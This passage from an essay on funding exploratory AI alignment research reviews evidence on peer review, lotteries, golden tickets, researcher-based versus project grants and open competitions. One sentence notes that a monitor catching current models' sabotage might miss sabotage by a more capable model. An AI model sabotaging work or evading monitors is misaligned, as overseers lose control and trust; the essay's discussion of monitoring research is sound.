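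But Avin assumes in his simulation that all scientists are equally able and that every funded project succeeds, so his lottery can never pick an incompetent applicant. That leaves out much of the case for peer review. Avin recounts that the philosopher Michael Polanyi defended it as a way to keep out "cranks and dabblers", even if it sometimes rejects a good original idea. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, replied that losing rare breakthroughs does much more harm than funding some bad projects. The simulation can't settle this disagreement because it includes no incompetent applicants. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* describes Avin as favouring a combination of peer review and lottery, which seems more realistic. For example, reviewers could reject the hopeless proposals and draw lots among the rest.

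### Paying someone to risk an early failure

A researcher with a grant still has to decide whether to try something new. In an influential 2011 model of this decision by the economist Gustavo Manso, a researcher works for two periods and can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one whose chance is uncertain. The new method is worse on average, but trying it reveals whether it is better than the familiar one.

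Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar method succeeds 60% of the time each year. The new method has a 45% chance of always succeeding, and otherwise it always fails. A researcher who tries the new method in the first year can keep using it if it works and go back to the familiar one if it doesn't. The table gives the average number of successes that the funder would reward under different terms.

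| Terms | Try the new method first | Use the familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward every success, two years guaranteed | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Reward every success, but stop funding after a first-year failure | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Reward only second-year success, two years guaranteed | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Reward every success, but give no results until the end | 1.05 | 1.20 |

With two guaranteed years of funding, trying the new method is slightly better than using the familiar one. If the funder stops paying after an early failure, the familiar method becomes the better choice, because the researcher loses the chance to recover. Manso therefore recommends tolerating early failure.

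Rewarding only later success makes the new method much more attractive, because the researcher can use what they learned in the first year. The late reward also keeps researchers from taking guaranteed funding and doing very little. Manso found that the best terms sometimes also reward early failure.

Timely feedback matters because exploring is useful only if the researcher can act on the result. Without feedback, a researcher who has tried the new method does best by returning to the familiar one in the second year, even though the new one may have worked. The funder also has to promise the second year's funding at the start. Otherwise, it may be tempted to fund someone else after a bad first year, and a researcher who expects that will stick to the familiar method from the beginning.

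This is compatible with the case for cheap first looks, because a funder can stop a project after a discouraging first stage and keep paying the researcher. In the example, the researcher drops the new method as soon as it fails and spends the second year on something else.

Ordinary annual renewal does the opposite of what Manso recommends. It rewards first-year results, threatens to end funding after a failure, and often ties researchers to deliverables they can't change when they learn something. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes US National Institutes of Health grants in similar terms. It reports more high-impact papers among comparable scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerated early failure. A five-month alignment fellowship that must end in a paper or benchmark probably also encourages fellows to choose safe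 projects.

### Knowing whether an approach has worked

In all these models, somebody can recognise success. Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists learn the exact value of an approach as soon as they try it, without using any resources to measure it. Avin's funder counts each completed project at its true value, and Manso's researcher knows after one period whether the method succeeded.

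Alignment researchers often have no early, reliable sign that an approach works. A monitor that catches every attempt at sabotage by current models could still miss sabotage by a more capable model, and theoretical work may produce nothing testable for years. Researchers can get quicker answers from some experiments, such as checking whether a tool finds faults they deliberately put into a model, but those answers may not hold for later models. Even in biology, the most novel discoveries often take the longest to win acceptance, according to *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*.

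Seeking novelty can also be a mistake when results are unreliable. Alexander and colleagues point out that if scientists sometimes misjudge an approach, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time because they avoid places others have already tried. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) makes a related objection to the priority rule. Kitcher and Strevens's defence of the rule depends on findings being replicable, but the rule discourages replication. If an alignment funder rewards only new directions, a good approach could stay abandoned after one misleading test.

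Manso's reward for long-term success is hard to use in alignment because a funder can't give it if nobody can tell who succeeded. The funder will probably reward something easier to see, such as publications, citations or the number of researchers who take up an approach. Crowded directions have more people available to cite and extend new work, so these rewards are likely to draw researchers back into them.

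## Experiments on how grant reviewers treat novel proposals

A researcher willing to try something new usually has to convince a panel of experts first. The panel may give a proposal a low score because the idea is poor or because it is unfamiliar, and the funder can't tell which from the score alone. Several teams have tried to separate the two explanations, mostly by studying medical researchers.

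### How experts score unfamiliar ideas

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for short proposals on hormone-related disease and received 150. Each of 142 evaluators scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it.

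Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a gap of about 0.9 to 1.1 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The pairings were random, so specialists can't simply have received worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. They doubt that evaluators were protecting their own interests, partly because scores fell steadily as proposals got closer, with no sudden drop for direct competitors.

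Their result on novelty matters more to an exploratory funder, but it is much less certain. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. After adjusting for topic, format and the author's record, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, slightly more novelty raised scores.

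Nobody can assign novelty at random, so this estimate depends on the controls. Without them, the gap is only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which could easily be chance. The adjusted gap of 2.67 points also comes from only 689 scores, covering at most 72 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that adding more controls generally widened the gap, but a change this large means the result depends heavily on whether they picked the right controls. They also accept that very novel proposals may really be worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower.

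### Seeing other people's scores

Many panels let reviewers see each other's opinions before giving a final score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this in two medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own. Any change was therefore a response to the scores themselves, not to another reviewer's insight into the proposal.

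Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own lowered their scores by an average of 0.76 points, compared with evaluators who saw similar scores, on scales of eight or nine points. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. In one of the competitions, evaluators also explained their decisions. After seeing lower scores, they mostly wrote about the proposal, often its weaknesses. After seeing similar or higher scores, they were more likely to write that they were confident in their first judgement or agreed with the others.

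These averages may overstate the imbalance. Evaluators who start with a very high score have little room to go up, and in the first competition they saw only lower scores. Among evaluators whose first score was in the middle of the range, who could have seen either lower or higher scores, the simplest comparison gives a fall of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it widens again in comparisons that control for the evaluator and the original score.

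If two reviewers disagree about a proposal and each sees the other's score, their average score falls by about 0.15 points on the full-sample figures and about 0.03 on the restricted figures. That would matter only for proposals close to the cutoff. The gap between their scores shrinks much more, by about 1.2 points on either set of figures, so sharing scores mainly hides one reviewer's enthusiasm.

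Lane and colleagues argue that extra attention to weaknesses favours proposals with few faults over those with large strengths and large faults. This is plausible but goes beyond what they measured, and they didn't compare novel proposals with ordinary ones. *Peer review* (2022) supports the claim that reviewers pay extra attention to weaknesses. In that experiment, reviewers read mock comments on a proposal, and the risks in the comments predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did.

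### What scientists would fund if they were in charge

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists choosing projects to fund would consider disagreement among reviewers as well as the average score. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects in order of their average score. They showed 313 researchers who had received NIH funding the titles and abstracts of real projects with invented panel scores, and asked them to rank four projects at a time.

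The scientists were slightly more likely to choose a project with more varied scores than one with the same average and less variation. For one extra unit of variance, they would accept an average 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale. The preference for disagreement was stronger among those who worked closest to a project's topic. The scientists showed no special preference for projects that split the panel into two opposing camps.

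These choices were hypothetical, and only 9% of the scientists contacted took part in Carson and colleagues' two studies. In the second, 250 other scientists each picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project with more varied scores than the ones they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, variation made no clear difference. So scientists may stop favoring projects that divide reviewers when budgets are cut.

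Carson and colleagues also disagree with Lane and colleagues about the effect of bad reviews. In Carson's ranking study, replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped. The setting could explain the difference, since Lane's evaluators were reconsidering their own judgement and might have worried about looking careless, while Carson's were reading thirty scores from strangers. But Carson and colleagues cite an analysis of real grant decisions in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were good. Real panels may therefore be harsher than scientists answering a survey.

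### Risk is not the same as novelty

The largest recent study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), examined real renewal decisions across 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant had produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

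| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| Results that were either great successes or failures | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Work that disrupted earlier findings instead of building on them | 11.1 points lower |
| A move away from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 points lower |

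Azoulay and Greenblatt found that more novel projects were more likely to be renewed, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Boudreau's evaluators were judging untested ideas, whereas a grant up for renewal has already won over one panel and produced some work. Novelty might therefore hurt an idea at the first stage and help it at the second. Azoulay and Greenblatt distinguish novelty from risk, since a project can combine topics for the first time using entirely reliable methods. They also found a steeper penalty for risk in more novel areas and among new investigators.

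It is hard to say how much of the penalty is a mistake. Reviewers at renewal know how the first period went, so some of the lower renewal rate may come from sensibly ending work that had failed. But the riskier grants that were renewed led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that the panels set the bar for risky work too high. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) argue that funders can't support high-risk research properly without reforming peer review, and as part of that case they discuss a study by Veugelers and colleagues of the European Research Council's funding choices.

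Reviewers also influence which proposals scientists submit. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 78% said they would change their research considerably if they didn't have to satisfy funding agencies, for example by being more ambitious or testing ideas that others thought unlikely to work. Even a perfectly fair panel would fund few new ideas if applicants expected it to reject them, and none of the experiments on reviewers can detect this effect.

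### How well scores predict results

Evidence from the NIH suggests that review panels predict a grant's success better than chance, so a funder could lose something by abandoning them. Among 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer related patents. These figures compare applicants with similar records whose proposals went to the same committee in the same year, so the panels weren't just rewarding famous names. If anything, the link was stronger for the rarest successes, with the same difference in score associated with about 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%.

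But individual grants varied enormously. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the biochemist Jeremy Berg observed that there was "a lot of scatter at every score", with some grants that barely won funding proving exceptionally successful. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top fifth and concluded that scores in this range did little to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones. Both conclusions can be right, because reviewers can often tell a strong proposal from a weak one but struggle to rank the strong ones, which they must do when a funder supports only 10% of applications.

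For an exploratory funder, the larger gap is that this evidence covers only funded grants. If a panel rejected a brilliant idea and nobody else funded it, the idea produced no papers that could show the panel was wrong. Citation counts also don't distinguish work in a new direction from good work on a popular topic.

### Lotteries, golden tickets and disagreement

Reformers have proposed several ways to keep expert review but give it less control over the final choice. A funder can hold a partial lottery among the proposals that pass review. It can use golden tickets, which let a single reviewer fund a project regardless of what the others think. It can also give extra credit to proposals that reviewers disagree about, as the scientists in Carson's study did.

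These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose five reviewers score three proposals from 1 to 9, with 9 the best, and the funder can afford only one. The last column adds 0.1 points for each unit of variance, the rate Carson and colleagues estimated.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Average with credit for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| B | 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
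| C | 9, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Ranking by average score selects A, while giving extra credit for reviewer disagreement selects B. A lottery among proposals averaging at least 6 gives A and B an equal chance. C can win only if the reviewer who gave it a 9 has a golden ticket to fund it regardless of the other scores.

The case for a lottery is strongest where scores carry little information, as Fang and colleagues found among the best-rated grants. A funder would lose little by drawing lots there. It would also gain a comparison group, which funders usually lack, because it could follow both the winners and the losers of a fair draw, who differ only by luck. But while a lottery can remove a bias against novel proposals, it can't favour them. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, ten of them very novel, and has money for ten grants. If reviewers let 30 proposals into the draw and only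 two of those are very novel, the funder will support 0.67 very novel projects on average. Drawing from all 100 would raise that average to one.

A golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer get a proposal funded, can favour novel ideas, but it also lets more bad ones through. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of recognising a good but strange idea. The chance that at least three do is under 1%, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Now suppose there are ten bad strange ideas for every good one, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of mistaking any given bad one for a good one. If every reviewer who likes an idea can use a ticket on it, only about 15% of the strange projects funded will be good. A funder of long shots might accept that rate. Limiting reviewers to one ticket each would probably help, since they would save it for the idea they believed in most.

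Giving credit for disagreement assumes that novel ideas divide reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others. If that holds elsewhere, disagreement is a poor way to find novelty, though it may still identify projects with unusual strengths. Giving credit for it also changes few funding decisions. When Carson and colleagues applied their scientists' preferences to four sets of project scores, the credit replaced about 4% to 6% of the funded projects, or around 10% using the preferences of the scientists closest to the topic.

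There is little direct evidence that any of these rules leads to more novel research. According to Carson and colleagues, some foundations have experimented with golden tickets, and one reformer has proposed a similar power for NIH programme officers. Carson and colleagues say the ideal test would randomly assign applications to different scoring rules and track the results over a long period, but they think a large version is probably politically impossible. In 2023, Franzoni and Stephan were running a related experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish philanthropy. Azoulay (2023) proposed four randomised trials of ways to reduce the penalty for risk at the NIH. Any of these experiments could show fairly quickly whether a rule changes which projects get money, but it would take much longer to show that those projects opened new directions.

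### Alignment panels

None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, so we can only infer how alignment panels would behave. Reviewers for alignment funders often work on directions that already have money, and they may favour those directions. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, however, specialists were hardest on proposals close to their own work. Those specialists didn't know whose proposals they were reading, but reviewers in a field as small as alignment can often guess. Boudreau and colleagues mention earlier evidence that NIH committees, which do know the applicants' names, favoured researchers close to their members. Either effect could be the stronger one on an alignment panel.

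A proposal for an entirely new direction has a different problem. Nobody on the panel specializes in it, so reviewers have to judge it by analogy with directions they know. For instance, someone who tests monitors on current models may see a theoretical proposal mainly as one with no experiments. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that this kind of reasoning explains the low scores for the most novel medical proposals. If they are right, adding more reviewers from established directions wouldn't help much, since they would tend to make the same mistake.

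An alignment funder could easily collect every reviewer's score before any discussion and keep the individual scores, which would preserve signs of enthusiasm that an average hides. If the medical figures carry over, giving proposals credit for reviewer disagreement would probably change only about three grants in a round of 60. Giving ten reviewers one golden ticket each could change up to ten. To avoid correlated bets, the funder should give some tickets to people who reject the assumptions that the rest of the panel shares.

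## Funding rules compared: free or fixed projects, open or specified topics

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but thought the third, altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. They gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers renewed the grant and told him they were glad he had ignored their advice. In 2007, he shared a Nobel Prize for the technique.

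Capecchi later said he would have lost his NIH funding if the gamble had failed. Other scientists presumably took similar gambles and lost their funding, but their stories are less well known. To find out whether funding rules affect how many people try something new, researchers need to compare many scientists or firms under different rules. They have done this fairly well for two rules: whether the funder pays for a person or a fixed project, and whether the funder or the applicant chooses the topic.

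### Paying for people or for projects

Capecchi's story comes from Azoulay and colleagues, whose comparison of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with the NIH is probably the best-known evidence for funding people. The institute typically appoints scientists for five years at a time. They stay at their own universities and can change projects freely. To renew an appointment, a scientist submits five notable papers and a short plan, then defends them before a panel of eminent outsiders. If the institute decides against renewal, it keeps paying for another two years. The NIH's standard grant typically lasts three to five years and funds a project the applicant has planned in detail. The money stops if the NIH doesn't renew the grant.

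The institute's first review seems to have been lenient. It ended 15.5% of appointments, while the second review ended 28.3% of those that remained. Scientists with more influential recent papers were more likely to pass the second review, but a better record made no clear difference at the first.

Letting researchers change projects can encourage exploration even if funding stays the same. In the earlier example of a familiar method and a riskier new one, trying the new one first was slightly better because the researcher could switch back after a failure. If the researcher had to keep one method for both years, the new one would average 0.9 successes and the familiar one 1.2. Azoulay and colleagues show more generally that anyone willing to explore on a fixed project would also explore if free to switch, and that some people would explore only if they could switch.

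To test this on real scientists, they followed 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they used as a comparison group 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, which were small enough that the winners still needed NIH grants. But the Howard Hughes scientists were already ahead before their appointments, with an average of 8.5 papers in the most cited 1% for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

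To make the groups more alike, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from career stage, gender, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding and influential papers as head of a laboratory, then gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance. In their main estimates, a prize winner with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance, and 19 times as much as one with a 5% chance. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, leaving 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners.

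They combined this with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's output changed. If a Howard Hughes scientist had always been more talented or hard-working than a prize winner, and this raised their output by the same amount before and after the appointment, the difference would cancel out. The method assumes that the two weighted groups' output would have changed equally without the appointments. They couldn't check this directly, but the groups' output had followed similar trends before the appointments.

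On this comparison, an appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 23% to 215%. It also depends on the method. A before-and-after comparison without the weighting gives 44%, while a simple comparison of the two groups after the appointments gives 162%. All of these estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

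The Howard Hughes scientists also published about 35% more papers that ranked below the least-cited paper of their earlier careers. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, and as evidence that the institute didn't simply pick rising stars. But people who write more papers will usually write more weak ones. The 35% figure comes from a weighted comparison without the before-and-after step, and the same kind of comparison shows total papers rising by about 25%, so weak papers increased only slightly faster than papers in general.

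An exploratory funder should care most about whether the scientists moved in new directions. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues used the standard subject keywords attached to medical papers, counting each keyword's age from its first appearance in the PubMed database. After their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists used newer keywords than the comparison group, and about 10% fewer of their keywords carried over from their earlier work. The shift towards newer keywords was small. If the estimate is a proportional change, like those for publications, the keywords became about 3% newer, or roughly seven months on an average age of 23 years. So the study provides much better evidence that free funding leads to influential work than that it leads to new research directions, and an alignment funder could easily get only the influential work.

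The benefits also took years to appear. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this delay, some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had started new projects at once. A funder who evaluated the programme at three years would have concluded that it had no effect, so the study gives little reassurance to an alignment funder who expects to need results within that time.

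### Other explanations for the Howard Hughes results

The institute may have chosen scientists who were about to branch out anyway. The weighting can only adjust for measurable differences, and an expert panel might notice ambition that hasn't yet led to papers. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups' earlier work was about equally novel, and that similar panels had chosen the prize winners. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

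Money could also explain part of the result, because the institute gave its scientists generous research budgets. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues cite Jacob and Lefgren, economists who found that additional NIH funding often had little or no effect on citations. That suggests extra money wasn't the main cause, but Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying this finding directly to the institute's scientists, who are an unusual group.

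Prestige seems to matter less. If scientists cited the Howard Hughes group more because of the institute's name, citations to the group's older papers should also have risen after the appointments. A separate study by Azoulay and two other researchers found only a modest increase. The appointments may have attracted better students, however. The 73 investigators trained 83 scientists who later won early-career prizes, about 1.1 per investigator, compared with 0.2 per scientist in the comparison group. If adventurous students chose these laboratories for their freedom, the funding rules still had an effect, but partly by bringing in different people.

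NIH reviewers gave applications from Howard Hughes scientists worse scores than those from the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues think this supports the view that NIH review discourages exploration, which would fit the penalty for risk that Azoulay and Greenblatt found in renewal decisions. But the Howard Hughes scientists may also have put less care into their applications because they already had other funding.

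We can't tell from this comparison which part of the institute's approach mattered most, because its scientists got long appointments, a lenient first review, freedom to switch projects, expert feedback and more money all at once. Azoulay emphasised the leniency, telling MIT News that researchers have to believe "short-term failure will not be punished". An alignment funder could offer that assurance fairly cheaply by guaranteeing several years of salary. Expert feedback is harder to provide in a small field, and Azoulay and colleagues worry that its quality would fall even at the institute if the programme grew much.

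Alignment funders would also find it harder to choose the right people. The institute picked scientists who already ran laboratories and had published influential work independently of their mentors. Many applicants for alignment grants have no such record, so a funder would have much less evidence of who would use the freedom well.

### Open and specified competitions side by side

A funder that gives researchers complete freedom can still limit which ideas it receives by choosing the topics of its calls. The best evidence comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which studied the US Air Force's research competitions for small firms. Before 2018, every competition asked for a specific technology, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018, the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology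 they thought it might need. It kept running specified competitions and used the same review process for both.

Three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. An open award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, while a specified award was worth $150,000 and lasted nine months. Both paid for an initial study, after which a firm could apply for a larger award to build a prototype.

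Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates how an outcome changes at the cutoff between winning and losing. The last firm to win and the first to lose usually have very similar proposals, so if winners do better than losers at the cutoff, the award probably caused the difference. The comparison would be unreliable if firms could push themselves above the cutoff, but the cutoff depended on the budget, no single evaluator controlled the ranking, and Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above it. Their main model also included firms further from the cutoff, giving them less weight and adjusting for rank. The results were similar when they used only the two firms on each side.

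The main sample has 2,283 firms that had not previously won one of these awards. Of these, 1,227 entered specified competitions and 1,056 entered open ones. The table shows the share of all these firms that achieved each outcome by January 2023 and the estimated effect of winning, in percentage points.

| Outcome after the decision | All firms | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
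|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| High-originality patent | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two more awards from the programme | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Open awards raised the chance of all four outcomes the Air Force wanted, though they were a third of the size. Specified awards had no positive effect on any of the four, and mainly helped firms win more awards from the same programme. Officials had already complained about firms that relied on repeat awards without selling anything to the military or private buyers. Specified awards had the same weakness between 2003 and 2016, before open competitions existed, so losing the best projects to open competitions doesn't fully explain their poor results.

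Some of these estimates are imprecise. Only six competitions were open, compared with 328 specified ones, so one unusual round could greatly affect the results. Howell and colleagues therefore also ran a test designed for small samples, using only firms within two places of the cutoff. They found strong evidence that open and specified awards differed in their effects on venture capital and high-originality patents. The evidence was weaker for military contracts, where a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two kinds of award had equal effects.

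A patent with a high originality score also may not contain a new idea. Howell and colleagues measured originality by how widely a patent's citations were spread across technical fields. A patent scores 0 if it cites earlier patents in only one field, and 0.8 if it splits its citations equally among five. The measure can identify inventions that draw on distant fields, but it doesn't show whether anyone else took up the approach. An alignment funder would need to know that before calling a research direction surprising.

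### Whether openness or the applicants made the difference

The open competitions attracted different firms. About 10% of applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2% in the specified competitions, and more were in places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues compared winners with losers in the same competition, so a better pool of applicants wouldn't by itself make an open award look useful. But start-ups might benefit more from any award, in which case the Air Force could have invited more start-ups and kept its specified topics.

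Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, which barely changed the results. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before trying an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and of a high-originality patent by about 11. The estimate for venture capital was also positive, but after the same adjustments it could have been due to chance. Because these firms applied under both rules, new applicants can't explain the whole effect of openness. Howell and colleagues calculate that, at worst, hidden differences between firms could account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital.

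They also compared specified topics with each other. They used software to analyse the wording of proposals and counted a topic as less specific if its proposals varied a lot in how closely they resembled the average one. The effect of winning an award on a firm's chance of a patent was 7.4 percentage points higher for less specific topics, or 5.8 after adjusting for the firm's characteristics. This supports the case for broader topics, but part of the gap seems to arise because awards on the narrowest topics reduced patenting.

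Howell and colleagues think open competitions worked because firms could propose useful technology that the military didn't know about. An award also gave a start-up evidence to show investors that it might win a very large customer. Their example is Anduril, a defence start-up founded in 2017, whose first government contract was an open Air Force award in 2019. By the end of 2023, it had at least $756 million in military contracts. Anduril might have succeeded without the award, so the comparison with firms that narrowly lost is much better evidence than this one case.

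Many firms in the open competitions were adapting technology they were already developing for private buyers. The closest equivalent in alignment would be a researcher from another field who realises that an existing method could help. The resulting research direction could count as surprising even if the method was decades old elsewhere. The Air Force results are therefore encouraging for a funder that suspects useful ideas exist outside its network, but they are much weaker evidence on whether open funding leads to ideas nobody has had.

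As a buyer, the Air Force could also tell fairly quickly whether it wanted a product, and it could follow a $50,000 award with a much larger contract. Howell and colleagues think the hope of such a contract led firms and investors to spend more of their own money. An alignment funder can promise larger grants later, but it rarely has a product to buy, and it may not know for years whether a method works. An AI company could offer a stronger incentive by committing to test promising outside methods on its own models.

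The failure of the Air Force's specified topics doesn't mean that alignment funders should stop listing topics. Most alignment calls list broad areas, which are less like a request for one kind of coating than like the US Department of Energy's competitions for small firms, which have covered areas as broad as geothermal energy. Howell found in earlier research that those awards did help firms. A list of broad areas may therefore avoid much of the harm done by narrow topics, although it could still discourage someone whose idea fits none of them.

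### The cost of moving scientists to a new topic

A funder that specifies a topic has to persuade people to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes by studying how scientists responded to NIH calls on particular topics. According to the American Council on Science and Health, he used data from 2002 to 2009 and judged how close each call was to a scientist's existing work by how similar the wording of its aims was to that of their earlier abstracts. He could then see how much more money it took to attract scientists whose work was further from the topic.

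Myers found that scientists need a lot of money to change direction even slightly. In a draft of his paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which he described as a small difference in practice, takes about an extra $1 million a year, or a fourfold increase in funds. The figure may have changed before publication, but he still concludes in the published paper that the costs of switching are large.

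Myers also found that the targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for these costs. In the draft, he judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal at the funding levels of the time.

High switching costs are a reason to use open calls, because scientists can propose something close to their existing work and the funder doesn't have to pay them to move. But most proposals will then stay close to existing work, which limits what an exploratory funder can expect from an open call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) observes that many breakthroughs happen only when researchers leave familiar territory. A funder hoping for such breakthroughs may need to pay for a year or two of learning before it can expect a useful proposal, which most project grants don't do.

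Getting researchers to move into alignment may cost less than Myers's figures suggest. The biomedical scientists he studied often had laboratories, equipment and staff suited to their topics, while many alignment researchers need little more than a salary and computing power. Some also enter the field because they worry about AI and would accept less money to work on it. But once researchers have built skills and a reputation in one alignment direction, moving them to another may be expensive too.

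### Many small grants or a few large ones

A funder also has to decide how many people to support with a given budget. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) compared how often recipients of different-sized grants used new ideas. They collected records of about 183,000 Japanese government grants, mostly in biology and medicine, that started between 1991 and 2013, and looked for "emerging keywords" in the papers each recipient published from three years before the grant began to six years after.

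A keyword counted as emerging in a given year if its use was growing faster than that of 95% of other keywords. It counted as highly successful if papers used it at least ten times as often a decade later, and more than 100 times in total. "Apoptosis", the term for programmed cell death, met this test in 1991, and research on the subject won a Nobel Prize in 2002.

Researchers with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords. But Ohniwa and colleagues found that the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year (roughly $45,000 at the time), produced the most emerging keywords per yen. Grant categories that spread small amounts among researchers without outstanding records also did well on this measure. They concluded that many small grants generate emerging topics better than a few large ones.

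That conclusion depends on how they measured effectiveness. They calculated

effectiveness = (*E* + 100 × *H*) / *I*

where *E* is the number of emerging keywords that recipients used in the six years after their grants began, *H* is the number of highly successful ones, and *I* is the total amount of the grants. They gave highly successful keywords extra weight because only about one emerging keyword in a hundred was highly successful.

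The formula counts everything the researcher published after receiving a grant, including papers they would have written without it. This makes small grants look better than they are. Suppose a researcher would use 10 emerging keywords with no grant, 11 with a grant of 1 million yen and 30 with a grant of 10 million. If we ignore highly successful keywords, the small grant scores 11 per million yen and the large grant scores 3. But the large grant added two keywords per million yen and the small grant added only one, so the large grant would be the better use of the funder's money.

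This is a serious problem for the Japanese grants because they didn't cover the lead researcher's salary. Universities were already paying most of the recipients, who could have done some of the work without the grant. Applicants for larger grants also faced tougher selection, so the researchers who won them differed from those who won small ones.

Emerging keywords also only loosely measure who had a new idea. Each one appeared nearly 500 times on average while it counted as emerging, so most of the researchers using it were joining a growing topic that someone else had started. It is useful to know whether a funding programme's researchers join such topics, but a funder looking for surprising directions would want to find the researchers behind the first few papers.

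The Howard Hughes results are compatible with those of Ohniwa and colleagues, though they may seem to support large grants. Howard Hughes scientists produced more per person but no more papers per dollar, and Japanese researchers with larger grants produced more per person but less per yen. In the Air Force competitions, firms did well with only $50,000, and raising the award to $75,000 in one round made no meaningful difference. Grant sizes weren't assigned at random in any of these comparisons, so a funder can't tell from them how much it would gain by dividing one large grant into ten small ones.

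For alignment, the best grant size probably depends on whether the researcher has other income. A professor with a salary and students can use $30,000 to test a strange idea, and a funder could pay for many such tests at once. An independent researcher might need the same $30,000 for rent and food, and have to start applying for the next grant within a few months. Small grants are therefore a reasonable way to fund exploration by people who already have jobs. To fund exploration by independent researchers, a funder will usually have to support fewer people for longer.

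## Tracing past breakthroughs back to the money that paid for them

Funders who can't wait years for a new programme's results can study old breakthroughs instead. The usual method is to pick a success, such as a missile or a heart operation, trace the discoveries it depended on, and find out who paid for each. This takes much less work than following thousands of grants forward in the hope that a few produce breakthroughs.

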